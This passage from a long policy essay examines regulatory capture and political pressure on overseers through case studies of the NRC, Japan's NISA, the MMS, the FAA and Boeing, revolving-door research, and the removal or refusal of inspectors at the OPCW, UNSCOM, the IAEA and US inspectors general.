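American politicians have since moved part of the way back towards the arrangement of 1954. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also called for staff cuts, a review of the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and a complete revision of the regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. In June, Trump dismissed one of the commissioners.

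Another order signed the same day bears more directly on the 1974 split, though it has had less attention. It allows the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional role, to authorise privately built test reactors without an NRC licence. If a company later asks the NRC to license a design that the department has tested, the first order directs the NRC not to revisit risks the department has already dealt with. Promotion and safety regulation remain in separate bodies, but the department that promotes reactors now decides some of the safety questions.

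Whether this is capture depends on how one defines the public interest. Supporters of the orders think the NRC's caution has kept coal plants open and so caused more deaths than it prevented, and a regulator that blocks safe reactors does fail the public. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation through elected politicians is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own, because voters can judge it. To meet their third requirement, a critic would need evidence that the industry brought about the orders, not just that it welcomed them.

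The orders may also change who works at the NRC. Staff who joined to find faults may leave, and people who want reactors built quickly may replace them. In the staffing model, a later president could not reverse that change just by signing another order.

### Fukushima's regulator

Until 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated between regulating the industry and promoting it. In March 2011 a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

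The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but gave it no binding instruction. TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they might interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, and the power companies' federation drew out negotiations on its behalf. Measures against severe accidents stayed voluntary. The commission concluded that the regulators and the companies they regulated had in effect swapped roles.

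Of the cases here, this one comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirements. The public interest is hard to dispute, because nobody argues that the public gained from leaving the plant exposed. The industry's intent and actions are on record, and it got the weak rules it lobbied for. It is less clear how much the lobbying contributed, since a regulator inside a ministry committed to nuclear power might have been lax anyway.

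The Diet's commission traced the accident to organisations and regulatory systems, not to the competence of particular individuals. Kurokawa wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. The commission could not test this claim, since every official it questioned had come up through the same system. But staff rotation makes it plausible, because an official who expects to return in two years to the side that promotes nuclear power has little reason to make enemies there and little time to learn how reactors fail.

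NISA lacked expertise, so it depended on the companies. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was supposed to check NISA's work, had the same weakness. In 1993 one of its working groups asked power companies to draft the explanation of why reactors need not be prepared for a long loss of all power. Fukushima suffered such a loss 18 years later.

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), reviewing the decade after the accident, contrasts two styles of regulation. In the "homework style", the regulator sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them satisfactorily as safe. An "objective-driven" regulator, like the American NRC, sets an aim, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and lets the operator choose the method. Officials can use the homework style without understanding the subject very well, but it will never reveal a danger that nobody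 thought to ask about. The objective-driven style could, if the regulator has enough experts of its own to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry, under a law that bars its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority has shown some independence. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. But a 2023 law moved the decision on how long reactors may operate back to the economy ministry, and the authority accepted the change by four votes to one. It still relies on the companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric disclosed that its staff might have manipulated earthquake data in the application to restart the Hamaoka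 plant. The authority, which an outside tip had alerted, halted its review.

### The Minerals Management Service

The American Minerals Management Service (MMS) had conflicting duties and a great deal of misconduct. The Interior Department created it in 1982 both to collect royalties from oil and gas companies and to police safety on their offshore platforms. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The presidential commission that investigated the spill thought MMS had had "a built-in incentive" to promote drilling since its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

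The most lurid misconduct involved staff who handled royalties that companies paid in oil and gas instead of money. The Interior Department's inspector general, quoted by the Center for Effective Government, found that nearly a third of these staff had socialised with and accepted gifts from companies they were doing business with between 2002 and 2006. In his *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* (2008), he told Congress that most of the staff were not involved and might not have known about it.

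Safety inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted gifts too, according to *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall 2010), an inspector general's report published five weeks after the blowout. Before 2007, companies paid for inspectors' lunches and their entry to shooting contests, and a contractor took two inspectors to a college football game on a private plane. One inspector emailed a friend at an oil company that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He told investigators that he had never received a gift in exchange for neglecting his duties.

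These friendships often began before the inspectors took their jobs. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators, explaining that almost all his inspectors had worked on the same platforms and had hunted and fished with company staff since childhood. MMS needed people with platform experience, and in that part of Louisiana they came from the industry, so the office could not easily have hired anyone else. It is hard to say that the job corrupted the inspectors, because their loyalties were already divided when they were hired.

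One inspector negotiated a job with Island Operating Company, a platform contractor he had previously worked for, while he was inspecting platforms that it ran. He had recorded 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of its platforms, but he recorded none in the four he carried out after the talks began. He certainly had a conflict of interest, but four inspections are too few to show whether it affected his work. At his earlier rate, he would have been expected to record only 1.4 violations in four visits, and the chance of recording none would have been about one in four.

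The inspector general found that annual ethics training had not stopped the gifts, but a dismissal seems to have done so. All staff in the Gulf region received the training, yet only one person there reported gifts and paid travel on the disclosure forms for 2005 to 2009. In January 2007, MMS dismissed Donald Howard, a regional supervisor who had accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from a drilling contractor. He had also improperly signed a letter that seemed integral to the contractor's efforts to collect $90 million in insurance. He later received a year's probation for failing to report a gift. Inspectors said the free lunches and shooting contests stopped after the dismissal. Devaney had told Congress that controls are far easier to introduce than character, but in Lake Charles one credible punishment seems to have changed the conduct of inspectors whose characters and friends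 were the same as before.

These problems at MMS may have had little to do with the spill. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports the dissenting view of Christopher Carrigan, a regulation scholar. He argued that MMS already kept its two functions apart, managing royalties from Colorado and safety mostly from the Gulf coast, and that the worst behaviour was largely in the royalty unit. He also reasoned that Congress would probably have noticed if collecting royalties had been undermining safety, but its oversight of MMS focused on royalties and paid little attention to safety. He blamed political and public pressure to produce energy. The Lake Charles report weakens his claim that the worst behaviour was largely in the royalty unit, but the Macondo well belonged to a different district, and nobody has linked the gifts to the decisions made there.

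The presidential commission likewise traced the failure to industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which had resisted or failed to support stronger rules and the money to enforce them, according to a passage reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). MMS first proposed requiring companies to run formal safety management systems in 1991, but it did not make them compulsory until after the spill. This is fair evidence that the industry acted to influence policy and that policy stayed where the industry wanted it, though politicians who wanted cheap oil and royalties share the responsibility.

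The commission added that better rules would not have been enough because MMS lacked people who could enforce them. KUNC's *oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) quotes its finding that the Interior Department "lacked the in-house expertise". Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that only four or five employees in Houston were overseeing BP's efforts. One of them worked 80 hours a week and still missed important engineering meetings. A federal employee told the commission's staff that the industry had ten times as much expertise as MMS in containing a deepwater leak. The problem was incompetence rather than unsuitability, and the remedy is to pay enough to attract specialists.

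The Interior Department broke MMS up within weeks of the spill. Carrigan doubted that this would help much. He found that American agencies that combine regulation with other functions perform worse on average, but thought this might be because it is hard to do several jobs at once. Separation can also make it harder to share information, and MMS's own offices had already struggled to pass each other production data.

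### Boeing's designated employees

The main weakness in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX was its dependence on Boeing's engineers. A formal conflict in the agency's mandate cannot explain what happened, because Congress stopped requiring it to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash in Florida. The old attitude outlasted the law for a time, and in 2003 the FAA began an initiative that treated the companies it regulated as customers.

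For decades the FAA has authorised manufacturers' employees to check parts of their own aircraft on its behalf. Under a scheme it joined in 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who did this work. Boeing controlled 28 of 87 certification plans at the start of the 737 MAX project and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

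The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not told the agency about a test they knew of, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software. Boeing itself considered such a delay potentially catastrophic. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure from the company. These employees were probably ordinary engineers in a job where doing it well could anger the people who decided their pay.

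Some of the failure resulted from deception. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. This does not necessarily mean that the FAA had sided with Boeing, and better hiring at the FAA would not have prevented the deception. But the FAA also made poor decisions when it had good information. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, which suggests a pattern. Manufacturers had also lobbied for wider delegation, which Congress granted three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

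In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. In 2020 Congress instead gave the FAA the power to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and made it illegal for the company's managers to interfere with them. The FAA, rather than the company, now screens these employees, but they still work for the company.

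The FAA took back the final check on each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and on each new 787, a larger aircraft, in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not replaced four bolts, and the FAA limited how many the company could build. The following month, a panel of experts commissioned by Congress reported that some Boeing employees who act for the FAA still feared retaliation. The FAA has nonetheless begun delegating more to Boeing again. It renewed the company's general authorisation for three years from June 2025, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors.

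### When there is only one regulator

These cases come from inquiries held after disasters, so they cannot show how often regulators side with industry. The same agencies licensed many reactors, wells and aircraft that never hurt anyone, and no commission investigated whether gifts or friendships influenced those decisions. Carpenter and Moss collected case studies of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which found that industry influence was real but limited by other forces.

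A worldwide body with sole authority over a dangerous technology would lack some of those limits. It would be safer in one respect, because it could recruit inspectors from outside the towns and companies where people in the industry become friends. But if only a few firms understood the technology, the body would depend on them even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, and secrecy would hide that dependence from newspapers and legislators.

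A single global regulator would have no peers to press it to act. The FAA was among the last major aviation authorities to ground the 737 MAX. China did so the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the European Union a day later, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA gave way on the third day. Had it been the only regulator in the world, the aircraft would have kept flying until the FAA changed its own mind.

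## Does the prospect of an industry job change official decisions?

Many officials later work for the companies they oversee, or for the law firms that defend those companies. Movement between a regulator and its industry, in either direction, is called the *revolving door*. Four inspections in Lake Charles were too few to show whether job talks had influenced one inspector, but economists have looked for the same effect in the records of thousands of officials.

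### Two ways to earn a job offer

The *quid pro quo* hypothesis is that officials go easy on a firm that might hire them, and the firm rewards them with a job. Neither side has to propose a deal, as long as officials expect the firm to hold strict treatment against them when it hires.

The *human capital* hypothesis leads to the opposite conclusion. If firms want people who understand the rules and know how the agency works, officials improve their prospects by mastering the job. Employers cannot see ability directly, so a record of heavy penalties also helps demonstrate it. The economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled both kinds of incentive in 1995.

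Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a less flattering variant, "regulatory schooling", in which officials favour complicated rules because knowing those rules will later earn them more. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, proposes a related "market expansion" theory, in which regulators increase the demand for their own services. Under both theories, the public gets needlessly complicated regulation, which is not necessarily lenient.

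| | Quid pro quo | Human capital or schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Leavers are softer than stayers, above all on the firm that hires them | Leavers are tougher, above all those bound for employers who value their expertise, or they favour complex rules |
| When enforcement is intense | Fewer officials leave for industry | More people join to learn the rules, and more leave to sell what they have learned |
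| After the hire | The firm has already had its favour, so nothing need change | The firm benefits from what the newcomer knows |

The last row is hard to test because knowing how a regulator works includes knowing whom to contact there. If a firm does better after hiring a former official, the official's expertise, contacts or both may be the reason.

### Lawyers and bank supervisors

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether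 the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They ignored whether the SEC won, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

SEC lawyers who left for law firms had enforcement records similar to those of other SEC lawyers, except that they obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Moving from the median to the upper quartile of firms' specialisation in SEC defence was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result is only weakly significant. The pattern held after controlling for elite law degrees, experience and each lawyer's estimated probability of leaving. These controls help address the possibility that better lawyers both win bigger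 penalties and get better job offers.

There were some signs of leniency. The link between later joining a specialist firm and criminal proceedings was weaker for SEC lawyers based in Washington, who had the best access to senior officials. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defence firms employed many of its former lawyers.

These data are seriously limited because they cover only cases in which the SEC filed charges. An official who wants to please a future employer would do better to prevent charges altogether, and the SEC does not publish the cases it drops. To address this, deHaan and colleagues looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have ignored. If officials who later left had been inclined to be lenient, the penalties in those cases should have shown it, and they did not. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO),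 a watchdog group, was not wholly reassured. He told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. POGO also reported in *Revolving Regulators* that the SEC's own inspector general had identified cases in which the revolving door seemed to have helped stave off action, including cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

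Lucca and colleagues studied whole workforces instead of cases, using about 34,000 career histories of American bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared staff flows with severe enforcement actions, such as the withdrawal of a bank's deposit insurance, by state and year. When enforcement was intense, more people joined the regulators and, to a smaller extent, more left for the private sector. Quid pro quo predicts fewer departures at such times, so the result favours schooling. The researchers call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", since total flows cannot reveal a favour to a particular bank.

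*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what happened after financial firms hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. The firms' shares rose by 0.6% on average, relative to their industry, when they announced a hire. In the following quarter the firms became less risky and did more to manage risk, especially if the recruit came from an agency that monitors such risks directly. This fits the idea that firms pay for expertise, though firms might also hire former regulators because they have already decided to be more careful. The study doesn't show how the recruits had treated those firms while in office.

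### Patent examiners and their future employers

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve patents, and most inventors file through law firms, which like to recruit former examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised group of examiners, so examiners cannot choose a favoured firm's easiest ones.

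Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The estimates hold when the researchers compare the same examiner's decisions on future employers and on other firms, and allow for differences in the quality of firms' applications. Later patents cited those granted to future employers 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

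Examiners who left for industry also favoured firms that never hired them, with grant rates 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. A tendency to join firms whose work they already admired would not explain this. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were recruiting, and weaker in recessions. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work, while those who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

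Examiners had a financial motive and little supervision. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a newly qualified patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Supervisors must approve every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this approval mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy with their own cases and have an incentive to keep output high. They stress that nothing in their data implies an explicit agreement, and that the prospect of a private job might also make examiners work harder.

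### Why the answers differ

The findings about SEC lawyers and patent examiners can both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose that career inspectors record a violation on 50% of their visits. An inspector who plans to leave for industry works harder and records one on 60% of visits to other firms, but on only 40% of visits to the firm that seems most likely to hire them, which accounts for a tenth of the total. This inspector's overall rate is 58%, so they look tough when compared with colleagues, even though a comparison of how they treat different firms would show favouritism.

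Something like this seems to happen at Moody's, a private credit rating agency. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes the economist Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 Moody's analysts. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, not the more lenient ones, but an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

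It also matters whether a prospective employer receives the decision. The SEC lawyers joined defence firms, and deHaan and colleagues found no lawyer who had joined a firm he or she had litigated against. A defence firm loses little if a future recruit is hard on another firm's client. Patent examiners' decisions, by contrast, went directly to prospective employers.

Visibility probably also explains part of the difference. A prosecution leaves a public court record and often draws press coverage, so toughness can build a reputation. Outsiders rarely notice when an examiner accepts a slightly weak application, but the firm that filed it may well notice. Officials would therefore have reason to be tough in public and lenient in private. The SEC study could not detect private leniency because it covered only cases that had become public.

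Unlike a decision in an individual case, a general rule applies to a whole industry, so no single firm has much reason to reward the official who wrote it. The official might still improve their job prospects by making the rule complicated or by avoiding a reputation for troubling companies.

### Evidence from across the American government

Most studies can identify officials who were considering an industry job only after those officials have left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) offers a way to observe the motive in people still in office. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave if their basic pay reaches a threshold. In payroll records for 22 million federal employees, the salaries of staff at 35 agencies clustered just below that threshold. About 31% of staff at these agencies held their pay down to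 avoid the ban, partly by forgoing promotions. The ban did not cover SEC staff until 2013, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after that.

This is strong evidence that outside jobs influence officials, but weaker evidence about how officials regulate. The agencies where salaries clustered imposed 51% fewer paperwork requirements than others and were less likely to make progress on new rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think this fits capture better than schooling, but they acknowledge that these agencies may differ in other ways that would reduce their rule-making. Some of these agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, mainly award grants.

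Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, by contrast, found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and business oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, and took more enforcement actions than those who did not move. They conclude that these officials were building their competence and reputation for later jobs. But the same pattern could arise if able officials were given the most demanding work and also received the best job offers, without making anything more complicated to help their careers.

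Emery and Faccio's 2025 study is the broadest on what firms gain from hiring former officials. It covers 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. About half of the firms had at least one person who had worked at one of 187 executive agencies. In each year after a firm hired somebody who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74–87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. People who had been out of government for longer brought no such advantage, which suggests that firms valued current knowledge or contacts.

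Firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year just before they hired an official, as we would expect if officials traded contracts for jobs. Emery and Faccio hesitate to draw that conclusion, because a firm might hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. The pattern also wasn't tied to the most powerful officials, who could have offered the largest favours. Some officials do trade favours for jobs, however. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, pleaded guilty to a felony and received a nine-month sentence for inflating the price of leasing aircraft from Boeing, her future employer.

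Even without such deals, the public paid more after firms hired former officials. These firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. The increases were concentrated in simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are a less plausible explanation. So the revolving door can be harmful even if the evidence supports the knowledge hypothesis, because a former official may know how to get more money out of their former agency.

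### People who arrive from industry

Officials who came from industry may be swayed by old loyalties rather than the prospect of a new job, and we can learn little about this from studying officials who leave. deHaan and colleagues had data on lawyers' earlier jobs for a subset of 195 lawyer-case pairings. In 141 of them the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and the outcomes were no softer or tougher than in the others.

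A study by the accounting scholar Sara Toynbee and her colleagues Mathew Kubic and Rui Silva found a bias that the court cases would have missed. They looked at SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements for errors. A reviewer who used to work for the accounting firm Deloitte, for example, was less likely to detect an error in statements that Deloitte had audited, Toynbee reports in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* The reviewers had no financial stake in the result and no continuing tie to the auditor. The bias faded as they spent more years at the SEC. Toynbee also sees a benefit in such recruits. She says in McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that they know the practical side and can focus on high-risk areas.

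The evidence on senior officials is older and less clear. In 1979 the political scientist William Gormley found that members of the Federal Communications Commission with a background in broadcasting were more likely to favour broadcasters. Jeffrey Cohen returned to the question in 1986, but scholars disagree about what he found. deHaan and colleagues cite him as support for Gormley, while Emery and Faccio report that he found industry background unimportant. Commissioners are also political appointees, so their party may explain their votes just as well as their previous jobs do.

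### Few employers, large pay gaps and scarce expertise

Oversight of a dangerous technology will probably resemble the patent office more than the courtroom. If only three or four firms can build the technology, nearly every decision concerns a possible employer. The patent examiners were lenient towards firms near the one that eventually hired them, presumably because they could not be sure which firm would have a vacancy. In such a small industry, the same caution would extend to every firm. Strong firms may benefit most. Among the 20 biggest American diversified banks, Brezis and Cariolle found that the five largest were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable knowledge and connections.

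Figures on company leaders give little idea of how common such moves are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a study of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 83 in the military and 65 at the Federal Reserve, but few or none at the FAA. The count excludes engineers who leave the FAA for middle-ranking jobs at manufacturers.

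The Danish finding is that lower public pay attracts more honest recruits, but low pay also makes an industry offer more tempting once they are in post. Overseers also cannot easily stop recruiting from industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the argument that existing agencies turn to industry's experts partly because they lack the expertise to regulate emerging technologies themselves.

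Experts may not stay long either. According to Lucca and colleagues, about 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and better-educated regulators left sooner. The real fall may be smaller, since someone who spent a year at a regulator in the 1980s might leave it off an online profile.

In the staffing model, faster turnover lowers the long-run share of unsuitable staff, because fewer sound staff stay long enough to become unsuitable. If everyone left at 20% a year instead of 10%, with the other base-case rates unchanged, the share would fall from 13.6% to 9.5%. But if the prospect of an industry job also doubled the yearly rate at which sound staff become unsuitable, from 1% to 2%, the share would return to 13.6%, and the staff would be less experienced.

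## What happens when governments can dismiss the overseers?

A government can threaten the job an official has now, whereas a company can offer a better one later. Governments can usually bring an oversight body under political control without ordering anyone to suppress a report. They dismiss a few people who brought bad news, others resign, and they choose the successors. Independent-minded people stop applying, and those who remain consider the risk to their jobs before they write. William Sullivan said he disowned his FBI division's finding on the civil rights movement out of concern for his job.

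The staffing model gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Here, unsuitable staff are those who would bend findings to suit the government. The model starts from the base case, in which 13.6% of staff are unsuitable, and the table shows the results after four years, the length of an American presidential term.

| What the government does | Sound staff leaving each year | Unsuitable share of recruits | Unsuitable staff after four years |
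|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Drives sound staff out | 30% | 5% | 16.5% |
| Recruits for loyalty | 10% | 50% | 28.9% |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 51.8% |

Driving overseers out does modest harm if someone impartial hires their replacements. It does far more harm if the authority that drives them out also does the hiring, because it can replace each of them with a loyalist. But the power to dismiss can also do good. Removing unsuitable staff faster was the most effective remedy in the same model. The effect therefore depends largely on whom governments dismiss.

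### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its member states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. In May 2000 those states reappointed the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani as director-general by acclamation, for a second four-year term due to end in May 2005. On 21 March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked the OPCW's Executive Council to declare no confidence in him. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), 17 members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, which fell short of the required two-thirds. The United States then called a special session of the member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states present voted for his dismissal.

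American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging finances, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case for war.

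Bustani complained to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges disagreed, ruling in July 2003 that ending an international official's contract early is an administrative act even if the motives are political. They called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and found the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that fixed terms protect the heads of international bodies, and that an unlimited power to cut those terms short would expose officials to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether Bustani was right about the American motives.

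The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for a year. The OPCW paid, so the United States, which had demanded the dismissal, bore only its share of the cost. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, observes that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. That is the best argument on the American side, because a director-general who has lost the confidence of the largest funders may be unable to do the job, whoever is to blame. But if that justifies removal, the largest funders can remove any director-general by withdrawing their confidence.

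### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

A government can also influence an inspectorate by lending it staff. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them. UNSCOM also needed those governments' intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents from it. From 1996 it eavesdropped on Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding them, which was arguably within its mandate.

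In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had gone much further. American officials told *The New York Times* that their agents had worked under cover on the inspection teams. *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military messages without the commission's knowledge. A member state, not the oversight body, caused this mission drift, and the people involved may have been loyal to their real employer, the United States.

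The affair helped to discredit UNSCOM, which had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. No UN weapons inspectors returned for nearly four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which hired its inspectors as UN employees. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, welcomed intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission share none in return. Some former inspectors complained that the new rules deprived the commission of its most experienced people, who worked for national governments and weapons laboratories.

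### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs its own inspectors, and its statute forbids them to take instructions from any government. The agency must recruit mainly for competence and integrity, but also consider geographical spread and each member state's contributions. Most professional staff have fixed-term contracts that normally end after seven years, though the agency keeps many inspectors longer. Someone who expects to go home to a job in a national nuclear programme may not want to offend that programme.

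Inspected states can also reject individual inspectors. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the agency tells a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each inspector it proposes to send. The state can object then or withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board.

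The UNSCOM affair shows why states want a veto over inspectors, since an inspector may turn out to be a spy. The veto also lets a state get rid of the inspectors who understand it best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors with expertise in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. They kept their jobs in Vienna but could no longer inspect in Iran, which can damage an inspectorate as much as dismissing them would.

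### American inspectors general

American law has given overseers two main kinds of protection against dismissal by the president. The weaker kind covers *inspectors general*, officials inside federal agencies who audit them and investigate fraud and abuse. Congress set up the inspector general system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. A president may dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific explanation. The stronger kind, *for-cause removal protection*, applied to the members of many regulatory commissions. A president could dismiss them only for specified faults, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

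On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government. Spector, reporting for Reuters, put the number at 17 or more, while Lerner and Rutledge, in *An Open Letter to the Inspectors General Community*, count more than 18 over the year. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the resulting lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, describes a two-sentence dismissal email that cited "changing priorities". Congress received no notice. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including the inspectors general for the defence, health and labour departments.

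In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously violated the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. She reasoned that the president could give Congress notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that missing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm". The notice rule gives Congress time to object, but it does not protect anyone's job if Congress stays silent. The claim for back pay was still open in July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial.

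The replacements matter at least as much as the dismissals. Lerner and Rutledge, journalists at ProPublica, write that political loyalists took several of the posts. The new inspector general at the labour department, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman. The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, an opinion piece by one of the dismissed inspectors general, reports that D'Esposito publicly declared his support for the administration's priorities and joined the labour secretary in demanding that banks freeze nearly $1 billion linked to benefit fraud. The writer has an obvious grievance, but he accepts that fighting fraud is a proper aim. He objects that an official who helps carry out a policy cannot later judge it impartially.

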